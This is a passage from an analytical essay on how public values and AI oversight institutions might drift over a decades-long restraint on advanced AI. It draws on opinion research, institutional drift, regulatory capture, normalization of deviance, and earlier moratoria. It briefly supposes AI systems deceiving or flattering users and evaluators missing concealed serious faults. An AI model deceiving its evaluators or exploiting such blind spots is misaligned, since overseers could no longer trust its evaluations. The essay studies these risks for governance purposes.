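Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson explain such differences by the arguments available to each side. In their moral argument theory, "individualizing" arguments are about harm, fairness and liberty, and nearly everyone finds them relevant. "Binding" arguments are about loyalty, authority and purity, and moral conservatives find them relevant but moral liberals do not. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if individualizing arguments support it better than they support its opposite. Acceptance of gay marriage has this advantage because people defend it with arguments about fairness and liberty and usually oppose it with arguments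 about purity and authority.

In the model, people now and then hear an argument for somebody else's opinion. Conservatives are equally likely to be swayed in either direction. Liberals are less likely to be swayed away from the advantaged opinion, by a fraction *a* that stands for the size of the advantage. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, *p* its share in the whole population, and *k* the yearly chance of hearing an argument and being open to it. Then the changes in one year are:

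Δ*l* = *k*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

Δ*c* = *k*(*p* − *c*)

Suppose that half the population is liberal and half conservative, support for the advantaged opinion starts at 50% in both groups, *k* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.4. In the first year, 2.5% of liberals switch to the advantaged opinion and 1.5% switch away from it, so their support rises by one point. Support among conservatives doesn't change that year, since they hear both sides equally often. But from the second year on, they meet slightly more people who hold the advantaged opinion, and their support rises too. After thirty years, even if nothing else in society changes, support is about 70% among liberals and 61% among conservatives.

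To test the theory, Strimling and colleagues asked 965 people in Greece and the US which arguments could support each side of the 33 questions. The two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly. Across all the questions, the correlation between argument advantage and the measured change in opinion was 0.63. It was 0.87 for the ten World Values Survey questions in their preregistered analysis and 0.54 for fifteen questions from another survey, with a margin of error extending almost to zero. Opinion also moved faster in societies where more people rely on individualizing arguments. The theory predicts this, but Inglehart's would predict much the same, since people who grow up in security tend to rely on such arguments more.

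A correlation of 0.63 means that argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation between questions. The clearest exception was immigrants' rights, which lost support despite having one of the largest advantages. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration gave people new worries about its economic consequences, which moral arguments don't capture. Acceptance of keeping money that one finds also rose quickly, although neither side had an advantage.

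Another problem is that people rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, and a side may come to seem fairer because it is winning. Older and younger raters gave nearly the same answers, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the mechanism more directly in an experiment that gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. The results supported the assumption about who is open to which arguments. Strimling told Nautilus that the theory also requires people to argue about the question.

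Since the method needs only ratings of arguments, researchers could apply it to questions about AI that have no survey history. If the theory is right, objections to AI that rest on tradition, or on the feeling that some tasks belong to humans, should lose support over a long period of restraint, whatever their merit. Objections that rest on harm should last longer. On the hospital-bed question, both sides can appeal to harm, because a machine might make fewer mistakes but be harder to hold to account, so the theory gives little reason to expect a strong trend. But the theory failed on immigration and may also fail on AI. It assumes that the arguments stay the same, and AI itself would keep changing during a slow transition.

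### Steady trends and random walks

A steady trend in opinion and a random walk can look alike for years. A trend of *μ* points a year moves opinion by *μt* points in *t* years. In a random walk, each year's step is as likely to go up as down, so the steps partly cancel, and the typical distance from the start after *t* years is *σ*√*t*, where *σ* is the typical size of a yearly step.

Suppose that the public's tolerance for risky AI rises by half a point a year and also moves up or down at random by about two points each year. After three years, the trend adds 1.5 points, while the random steps typically add up to a shift of 3.5 in either direction. The two are equal after sixteen years, at 8 points each, and after thirty the trend reaches 15 points and the random steps about 11. A conference that met every three years, as MIRI's draft treaty provides, would mostly see noise if it compared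 each survey only with the one before. Overseers can allow for a trend in advance, but for a random walk they can only estimate how far opinion might stray.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) has data for comparing the two. The researchers tried to predict the popularity of 63 moral opinions from the General Social Survey in 2018, using data available two, four, six and eight years earlier. One forecast assumed no change, one extended each opinion's past trend, and one used argument advantage. The table below gives the square root of each forecast's mean squared error, in percentage points. The no-change forecast's error is the typical size of the change, so the last two columns show how it would have grown from its two-year value under a pure random walk and under a pure trend.

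| Years ahead | Error: no change | Error: past trend | Error: arguments | If a pure random walk | If a pure trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 11.7 |

American moral opinion moved further than it would have in a random walk, but less far than in a pure trend. Sampling error inflates the two-year figure most, so the trend was probably somewhat stronger than it appears in the table. However, all the forecasts end in 2018, and eight years is much shorter than thirty.

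The researchers then published predictions for the next survey before its data came out, but these did less well. On the 60 opinions that the 2021 survey covered, the argument forecast had a typical error of 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change. It got the direction of change right for 68% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out 14 questions connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol raised this to 76%, but the researchers decided to exclude them after seeing the results. The pandemic had also forced the survey online, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%.

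At least in the US, the direction of value change is partly predictable, but its size is much less predictable. Strimling and colleagues argue that events matter less over longer periods, while arguments continue to shift opinion. This seems right for a public that argues about the same questions for decades. But a slow AI transition could bring a shock on the scale of the Capitol attack every few years, which may leave no quiet period long enough for a trend to outweigh the effects of events.

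### Whether people notice their own change

Overseers may need forecasts because they may not be able to tell when their own values have shifted. The best-known evidence for this is *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). In its study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some also rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The study then compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted for the coming decade with what 40-year-olds recalled of the same decade of life. At every age, people recalled more change than they predicted. The gap was smaller among older people but remained after 50.

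Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that nobody had followed the same people over time, so the error could be in participants' memories. Quoidbach and colleagues could partly answer this for personality, because the change people recalled was about as large as the change measured in a separate long-running study, but they had no such check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler flaw, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) illustrates. Someone who scores 50 on a scale of extraversion might expect to move 15 points in ten years without knowing in which direction. Her best single guess is the average of 35 and 65, which is 50, so she seems to predict no change even though she expects a good deal of it. Quoidbach and colleagues had also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change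 as a person, which avoids the problem, and the gap remained. But they didn't ask this about values.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average across measures of personality, values and quiz performance, participants predicted much less change than they went on to show. They also recalled less change than they had shown.

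Some of that shortfall is probably an artefact. The panel studies of adult values found that people waver around settled opinions, which is partly why two ratings a year apart differ. A prediction made minutes after the first rating contains little of this wavering, so the predicted change will look too small even if the person has judged her lasting change correctly. Molouki and colleagues also found that participants expected more improvement than they got. This is harder to explain by random wavering, which should average out. Those whose ratings fell had mostly not predicted it.

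Whether people seem to underestimate changes in their life satisfaction depends on whether researchers look at averages or individuals. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) compared 2,390 Americans' predictions with how satisfied they were nine years later. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average predicted change was 0.82 points and the average actual change was 0.97, so people underestimated the change on average, as the illusion predicts. Yet only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Life satisfaction isn't a value, but the average could easily differ from the typical person in the same way for values.

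People may misjudge others' stability as well. Participants in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* thought that people with extreme political views were less likely to change than moderates, but surveys in the US and the Netherlands showed extreme views becoming more moderate over the years. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else they were asked about, although it changes about as much as self-esteem or income.

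The illusion is therefore probably weaker than its name suggests, but overseers still have little reason to trust their own sense of whether their values have drifted. A regulator who wonders in 2045 whether her standards have slipped since 2030 has to rely on her memory of them, and the follow-up study suggests she will remember them as closer to her current standards than they were. If she does notice a change, she may see it as an improvement. She would learn more by comparing her answers to the same questions in 2030 and 2045.

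Culture may also affect how much people expect their values to change. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their values to change less in the future than they recalled them changing in the past, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they recalled. The paper links this difference to how distant people feel from their past selves, which the British felt more strongly. If officials are like these participants, Western and Chinese members of a council could start out disagreeing about how far their own values were likely to drift.

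## How oversight institutions change while their rules stay the same

An oversight body can keep its founding rules and still do something quite different from what its founders intended, even if nobody in it changes their values. This institutional drift matters for any restraint on AI with a written exit condition, because officials can gradually change the test they apply while the wording stays the same for thirty years.

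A treaty might end the restraint once independent evaluators agree that superintelligence would be "safe enough", which its negotiators take to mean fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 demanding tests. Most of them would still be around in year 5 to explain what they meant, but few would be in year 30, and their successors would have only the phrase and many precedents to go on.

### Old rules in a changed world

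In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) asked why American social programmes protected people less than they once had, although their opponents had failed to abolish most of them. He described three ways to change a policy without repealing it.

Policy drift happens when a rule stays the same while circumstances change around it. It can be deliberate even when it looks like neglect. In 1974, Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, ERISA, with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Before then, independent insurers had run most plans and spread medical costs across many firms. Companies then rushed to finance their own plans, which let them escape state rules and share less risk with other firms. The clause increasingly hindered states trying to help the uninsured. To keep it, employers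 only had to stop Congress from amending it, which they managed fairly easily.

Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones. American conservatives couldn't dismantle Social Security, the public pension system, but whenever they had enough power they created tax breaks for private retirement accounts that compete with it. Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose. For example, tax breaks for workplace benefits leave employers free to use the benefits to win their workers' goodwill or keep unions out.

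Hacker argues that the likely kind of change depends on how hard a rule is to amend and how easily people inside the institution can change the way they apply it. Changing how a rule is applied is easier when it leaves a lot of discretion and has few organised defenders.

| | Hard to bend from within | Easy to bend from within |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to amend | Policy drift | Conversion |
| Easy to amend | Layering | Open revision or repeal |

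Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, took this as a warning to people on the left who trusted that Social Security would last. So many people can block legislation in the American system that it is extremely difficult to abolish a programme and also difficult to update one. Mahoney and Thelen (2010) fill in the table differently, expecting drift where officials have a lot of discretion, because those officials can neglect to enforce a rule. Both routes seem possible, so precise wording gives only partial protection.

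Amendments to the MIRI draft treaty need consensus, which puts its rules in the top row of the table. The limit on the size of training runs is precise, so better algorithms would weaken it through policy drift. Even if the ban on research held algorithmic progress to 20% a year, a training run just under the limit in year 30 could produce a model that would have needed about 237 times as much computing power when the treaty was signed.

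An exit condition like "safe enough" is easier to convert to other purposes, since officials have to decide what it means. In year 5, a refusal would probably mean that evaluators thought a system was dangerous. By year 30, governments might have learned to use refusals to protect jobs or keep out a rival's companies, and "safe enough" would then mean safe for their own interests.

Layering could weaken the condition without anyone reinterpreting it. Suppose in year 8 the council adds a fast track for medical systems, which only have to do better than current treatment. Other industries ask for the same, and by year 30 nearly every application goes through a fast track. The original condition still exists, but officials have spent two decades approving systems for being better than the alternative, and they might well judge superintelligence the same way.

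### When means become ends

Officials may also lose sight of what a rule is for. The sociologist Robert Merton (1940) described goal displacement, in which people who follow a rule to reach a goal can come to value following it for its own sake. Peter Blau (1955) documented an example in an American state employment agency, whose managers judged officials by how many interviews they held with job seekers. The officials hurried through interviews and did less to find people jobs.

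An AI oversight body would probably measure safety with a set of standard tests. In year 5, a good score would be evidence that a system was safe enough. By year 30, officials who had built their careers on those tests might treat a good score as the definition of "safe enough", even if newer systems failed in ways that no test covered.

Success can displace a goal too. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began raising money to fight polio in 1938. When a vaccine removed most of the need for its work in the 1950s, it turned to birth defects instead of closing. Few people would object to that, but if an AI oversight body had to close once the exit condition was met, its staff would have a similar reason to look for new dangers, and they would also judge whether those dangers were serious.

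Companies waiting for approval would push in the opposite direction. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen simply because the regulator depends on the industry's knowledge, even without bribes or promises of jobs. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's urging.

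This sort of dependence could be worse with AI, because few people outside the companies know how to build the most capable systems. In year 5, the oversight body might still employ some people who had recently built them. By year 30, nearly everything its staff knew about current systems could come from the developers, who would then have a large influence on what level of safety the body considered achievable and therefore reasonable to demand. Capture is hard to prove, though, since a regulator that starts agreeing with an industry may have been persuaded by good evidence.

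### Exceptions and rare cases

Staff who are neither captured nor careless can still lower a standard by making a series of exceptions. The best-known account of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal these joints without being damaged by hot gas. Engineers had found such damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the rings had enough safety margin, and the flights continued.

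More damage followed, and each time the engineers had a precedent for accepting it. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, noted that they claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests suggested that a ring would fail only at a depth of a full radius. But the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. In 1985, managers put a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for flight after flight.

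Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed their own procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. A successful flight was weak evidence that the last exception had been harmless, but it seemed like confirmation. The shuttle programme completed 24 flights in a row before the Challenger disaster. Even if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38% chance of completing that many.

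Small exceptions could add up to a large change in the risk an AI oversight body accepts. Suppose the body at first tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, then once a year approves a system that is 10% more likely to fail than the worst it has approved so far. The tolerated rate would be about 1 in 6,200 after 5 years and 1 in 570 after 30, more than seventeen times the original, though no official would have approved a large change. Some standards are too strict at first, and relaxing them is a form of learning if somebody has shown that the new level is safe, rather than only observed that nothing has gone wrong yet.

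Standards can also become stricter without anybody intending it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. Their first experiment had 21 participants and 1,000 dots. At first, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and by the end these participants called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a constant share didn't change their judgments.

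The effect appeared even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer. In another experiment, asking people to be consistent did not help, and offering $10 to the five most consistent participants reduced the effect by only about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure. When blue dots became more common instead, people grew less willing to call a dot blue.

In the experiment closest to the work of an oversight body, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to classify the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%, and these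 students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. The share stayed at a third for the other students, and they did not become more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

The participants were Harvard students in a single session, with no training, precedents or written standard to guide them. Professional evaluators' standards might change less, or they might change more over a career. The experiments fit well with Vaughan's account, although the standards moved in opposite directions. In both cases, people may have judged each new example partly by comparing it with recent ones, so another damaged seal looked ordinary once damage was common, and a doubtful proposal stood out once unethical ones were rare.

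If this is right, whether the standard for "safe enough" rose or fell would depend on how well safety research was going. Evaluators in year 5 who regularly saw AI systems deceive people might approve one that merely flattered its users. If deception had become very rare by year 30, their successors might reject a system for the same flattery, and the restraint would become harder to lift as the systems got safer. If serious failures became more common, evaluators might get used to them and lower their standards when high standards mattered most.

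Rarity can also make hidden faults easier to miss. People who search luggage scans for weapons or medical images for tumours, including experts, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. An evaluator in year 30 might therefore judge a visible minor fault more harshly and also be more likely to miss a concealed serious one.

### The founders' dilemma

A government that creates an agency can try to prevent some of this by setting the procedures the agency must follow. In 1970, the US Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency make rules on air pollution with few procedural requirements, but in 1977 it imposed a much more intricate procedure. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast treat such procedures as a way for politicians to guard against bureaucratic drift, in which an agency departs from the wishes of the coalition that created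 it. On their account, politicians steer the agency in advance because they may be unable to correct it afterwards.

A hypothetical agency shows why correction is difficult. Its possible readings of "safe enough" run from 0, which no system could pass, to 100, which every system would pass. One founding government prefers 30, the other prefers 50, and they agree on 40. The agency's staff also prefer 50, and over a few years their rulings move the working standard there. The stricter government objects, but it can't reverse the change without the consent of the other, which now has the standard it wanted. Staff could set any standard between 30 and 50 without being overruled, because the two governments would never agree on how to change it.

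Close political control is the obvious remedy, but the founding coalition won't always be in power to exercise it, as Horn and Shepsle (1989) pointed out in a commentary on the article by McCubbins and his co-authors. A later coalition can redirect the agency, which is called coalitional drift. Founders can guard against this by insulating the agency, for example with fixed terms for its leaders or a secure budget, but these protections also make it easier for the agency to ignore the founders themselves.

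A simple formula shows the trade-off. Let *C* be the standard preferred by the coalition in power, *A* the standard preferred by the agency's staff, and *s* the agency's insulation, from 0 for complete political control to 1 for complete independence. The working standard is then:

standard = (1 − *s*)*C* + *sA*

The founders want 40 and the staff want 50. In year 5 the founding coalition is still in power, so *C* is 40. By year 30, a more permissive coalition has replaced it, and *C* is 70.

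| Insulation | Standard in year 5 | Standard in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 40 | 70 |
| Half (*s* = 0.5) | 45 | 60 |
| Full (*s* = 1) | 50 | 50 |

Full insulation moves the standard 10 points further from the founders' wishes in year 5 but 20 points closer in year 30, so the longer they expect the restraint to last, the more sense it makes to insulate the agency. This assumes that the staff still want a standard of 50 after thirty years, but insulation only keeps out the values of later governments and doesn't stop the agency's own values from changing. If new recruits, habit or dependence on developers had moved the staff to 80, full insulation would give a standard of 80, which is further from the founders' wishes than the standard under complete political control.

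Stephenson argues in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* that, contrary to common belief, moderately insulating an agency from political control can make it more responsive to majorities, because elected leaders usually stand to one side of the majority or the other. Suppose the public wants a standard set at 40, successive governments alternate between wanting 20 and 60, and agency staff want 65. Complete political control leaves the standard 20 points from what the public wants, and complete independence leaves it 25 points away. If the agency is half insulated, so that the standard falls midway between what the government and the staff want, it alternates between 42.5 and 62.5, and the average distance falls to 12.5.

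Some independence also helps against policy drift, since somebody has to adjust old rules to new circumstances. Callander and Krehbiel's model shows that agency autonomy, combined with a requirement for large legislative majorities, can offset the changing effects of a fixed law. The offset can be complete in principle, but it rarely is in the model, because legislators who control the agenda use that control to gain at the expense of others. The MIRI draft is a compromise of this kind, since its technical body can revise the limits on research unless the council vetoes the change. That makes the limits less likely to become obsolete, but it also gives the technical body more room to pursue its own aims.

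### What happened to judges with jobs for life

US Supreme Court justices are about as well insulated from political pressure as any officials. They serve for life, and in practice Congress does not remove them for their rulings. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined whether justices keep the outlook they had when appointed, using their votes to place each one on a line from liberal to conservative in every annual term. Of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005, 22 moved significantly. Twelve went left, seven went right and three moved in both directions.

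Presidents could predict their appointees' behaviour fairly well at first. Newspaper editorials from the time of the nomination predicted a justice's first-term score well, but the typical error was 37% larger by the tenth term. Sandra Day O'Connor stayed close to her original position for about a decade, then moved gradually left. Epstein and colleagues think she probably wouldn't have cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003 without this shift.

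Justices didn't necessarily notice that their views had changed. Harry Blackmun voted to uphold existing death penalty laws in 1972 but had renounced the death penalty by 1994. Between those years, he told a reporter that he didn't think he had become more liberal, and that the Court had changed instead.

The scores alone don't show whether a justice moved because of new values or new factual beliefs. Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) also warn in *Measuring Political Preferences* that it is circular to use scores based on votes to explain those same votes. They consider such scores better suited to describing change over time. The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth objected that a change in voting doesn't show how much the change matters, according to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, a later study that reviews the debate. O'Connor's vote suggests that such a change sometimes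 matters a good deal, at least on a closely divided court.

Changes in the cases cause more trouble. If a court that used to hear moderate claims starts hearing radical ones, a justice with constant views will reject more of them and may seem to have grown more conservative. Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, thinks this happened in the early 1970s. The usual scores put the Court at a conservative peak at about the time it legalised abortion and struck down the death penalty. Bailey's alternative scores compare different periods more directly, partly by using 2,380 instances of justices giving their opinion of earlier cases. They suggest that the Court did move right but was still fairly liberal and was hearing a very liberal set of cases.

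An AI oversight body would have the same problem, because the systems it reviewed in year 30 would be very different from those it reviewed in year 5. A falling approval rate could mean that its members had become stricter or that developers had become more ambitious. Asking current members to judge old applications would help distinguish between these explanations.

The usual scores also can't detect a shift that the whole Court shares, and this limitation matters even more for AI. To compare one year with another, the method assumes that if all the justices seem to move equally in one direction, the cases have changed rather than the justices. Overseers of AI would live through the same events and work with the same technology, so a shared shift is quite likely. By year 30, they might all accept a system that they all would have rejected in year 5, and scores of this kind would show no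 movement.

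## What happened to earlier long restraints on technology

Three earlier restraints are the closest precedents for an exit condition on AI. In 1982, the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to pause commercial whaling while scientists assessed how many whales were left. The scientists worked out how to set safe catches long ago, but the pause is still in force. By contrast, Britain's regulator now wants to double the 14-day limit on embryo research that became law in 1990. Biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 restarted most of them within a year or two, and within a decade the US government had dropped most of the safety rules that replaced the pause.

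### How a pause on whaling became permanent

The governments that founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 wanted whaling to continue, and most of the early members hunted whales. Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018) quotes their convention's aim of conserving whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Members proposed a moratorium 29 times between 1972 and 1982, and only one proposal passed, in 1982, by 25 votes to 7. In the decade before that vote, membership had grown from about fifteen countries to nearly forty, and many of the new members had no whaling industry.

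In its own history, *The 'moratorium'*, the IWC gives two main reasons for the decision. Members couldn't agree on catch limits because the science was too uncertain, and they differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all. The exit condition addressed only the uncertainty. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the IWC was supposed to carry out a full assessment by 1990 and consider catch limits above zero. The members extended the pause that year.

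The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a procedure for setting safe catches from estimates of whale numbers and records of past hunting. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the IWC's members would not adopt it. They approved it the next year but, according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), did not write it into the binding rules. Before hunting could resume, they also wanted a scheme of inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to their limits.

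The members negotiated over that scheme for twelve years and never finished it. They disagreed about how many observers to put on ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a compromise under which whaling would resume only in countries' own waters for the first few years. Some governments objected to linking the scheme to an end of the moratorium, although its purpose was to regulate whaling once the moratorium ended. The working group gave up in 2006. In *Resolution 2007-5* (2007), the members declared that the reasons for the moratorium were still relevant and that the IWC had not yet completed the measures needed to regulate whaling, which the members themselves were responsible for completing.

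The voting rule also made the pause hard to end. A change to the IWC's binding rules needs three-quarters of the votes cast. Until 1982, this let just over a quarter of the members block a ban on whaling, and afterwards it let the same share block the ban's repeal. In 2006, members who considered the moratorium no longer necessary won a vote on a non-binding declaration by 33 to 32. By 2018 they had lost that majority. Scroll.in's *Japan to quit International Whaling Commission, resume commercial hunts from July 2019* reports that Japan's proposal to lift the moratorium received 27 votes, with 41 against, when it needed 51 to pass.

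Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019, and the ministry promised to work to "restore the original functions of the IWC". The next day, Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, with quotas based on a method the IWC had adopted. The industry was small by then. The Tokyo Foundation put the new catch limit at 227 whales, compared with a peak quota of 1,454 during the moratorium, when Japan hunted under permits for scientific research. Two other countries had already resumed commercial whaling despite the moratorium. Norway lodged a formal objection and resumed in 1993. Iceland left the IWC in 1992, rejoined ten years later with its own objection, and resumed in 2006, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 October 2016* (2016).

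The latest attempt to lift the moratorium on commercial whaling came in the autumn of 2026, when Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a way to resume the practice. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that the proposal was dropped on the last day of the commission's meeting, leaving the 40-year-old moratorium in place.

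New evidence explains little of this. By 1994 the members had accepted a scientific method for setting catch limits, and some governments were asking to resume hunting certain stocks of minke whales. However, Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they had reported, which was a good reason to insist on inspectors. The members' interests explain more, because most of them no longer hunted whales and had nothing to lose from a permanent ban.

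Values changed as well, most clearly in Australia. Its last whaling station closed in 1978, and in the same year a government inquiry recommended that the country oppose whaling everywhere, partly because whales might be highly intelligent. Australia has since opposed all commercial whaling, even hunts that would not endanger any stock, so its shift reflects a change in values and not just new estimates of whale numbers. For many other IWC members, the votes don't show whether a government rejected whaling in principle or merely distrusted the inspection plans. Much of the shift within the IWC came from new countries joining, just as an agency's values can change through recruitment. The 1982 vote shows that a good deal of this happened before the pause began.

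### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the 14-day limit in 1984. The committee wanted to let researchers study human embryos while giving the embryos some protection. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990 and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license the research. Many other countries adopted similar rules.

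Researchers must stop growing a human embryo at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the streak marks the start of the stage at which the embryo forms its main layers of cells. From about then the embryo can no longer split into twins, so it is a definite individual for the first time. The exact number was chosen partly for convenience, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

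For most of its history, the 14-day rule did not constrain researchers, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Laboratories now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that advises on ethics in medicine and biology.

The scientists' own guidelines changed first. In 2016 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) listed research beyond 14 days as prohibited, but in May 2021 it took that research off the list. According to the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, the new guidelines did not put the research in any other category and instead called for public conversations about whether to allow it. An article published by the Royal Society of Canada objected that the ISSCR had removed the rule before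 anyone had consulted the public, who might have wanted to keep the limit or even shorten it.

*HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* reported in 2024 that the board of Britain's regulator favoured allowing embryo research up to 28 days, with a separate justification for each project. The board expected research on the third and fourth weeks of development to help explain early problems in pregnancy and congenital diseases. It also cited evidence that most of the public would support a longer limit, and Thompson added that bioscience was one of the country's growth industries.

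None of this has changed the law. In a June briefing for a *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA called parts of the 1990 framework increasingly out of date. The Nuffield Council was due to publish a review that autumn, after a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants. In early December, 36 years after the limit became law, the Council's *Public dialogue* material still presented the future of the rule as an open question.

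The Warnock committee's reasons for the 14-day limit are as good or bad as they were in 1984, since nobody has discovered that the primitive streak appears later than the committee thought. But researchers have learned how to keep embryos alive for longer, and this created an interest in doing so. If scientists accepted the limit in 1984 because it didn't hinder their work, their wish for a longer one now needn't reflect any change in their values.

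The public's values may have changed, but we can't tell from the record. A study covered in BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* found that people largely backed an extension. We could tell whether this support is new only if someone had asked people in 1984 whether they would accept 28 days if it led to treatments for miscarriage. One of the HFEA's arguments does suggest a shift. Its board reasoned that because embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to get the most value out of each embryo. Someone who had reluctantly agreed to 14 days as a compromise in 1984 would probably not have accepted that argument. The board took the compromise as settled and reasoned from it, much as the shuttle engineers reasoned from earlier flights.

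### Recombinant DNA, where evidence did most of the work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have joined together from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Berg and his colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

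In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments, required sealed laboratories for the riskiest permitted ones, and required many others to use weakened strains of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

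Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times after that. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

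Interests were changing too. Genentech, the first big company based on the technique, started in 1976, and its scientists had bacteria making human insulin two years later. Universities and companies had strong reasons to want looser rules just as the reassuring results appeared, so timing alone can't show whether interests or evidence mattered more. The mouse experiment is the best reason to think evidence did, because its designers had specified the danger they were testing for, and the result could have confirmed it.

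There is little sign that the scientists' values changed. The organisers of Asilomar had limited the agenda to safety and left out wider questions, such as whether people should redesign living things at all. The people involved also stayed largely the same. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and within a few years was calling the whole alarm a mistake. He had changed his mind about the facts, having come to think the dangers were imaginary. Recombinant DNA is therefore weak evidence about how a restraint changes over decades, but it shows that an exit condition can work more or less as intended when the same people remain in charge and the hazard can be tested on mice.

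### Would an AI pause become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett says he thinks moratoria on technology tend either to end quickly, like the one on recombinant DNA, or to turn into indefinite bans, like those on human cloning. He put the chance that society will restrict advanced AI indefinitely at between 10% and 50%. He counted legal restrictions as indefinite if they have no fixed end date and delay the technology's spread by more than ten years.

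Barnett sees three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody can build it, or keep extending a temporary pause. His example of the last is Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its reactors.

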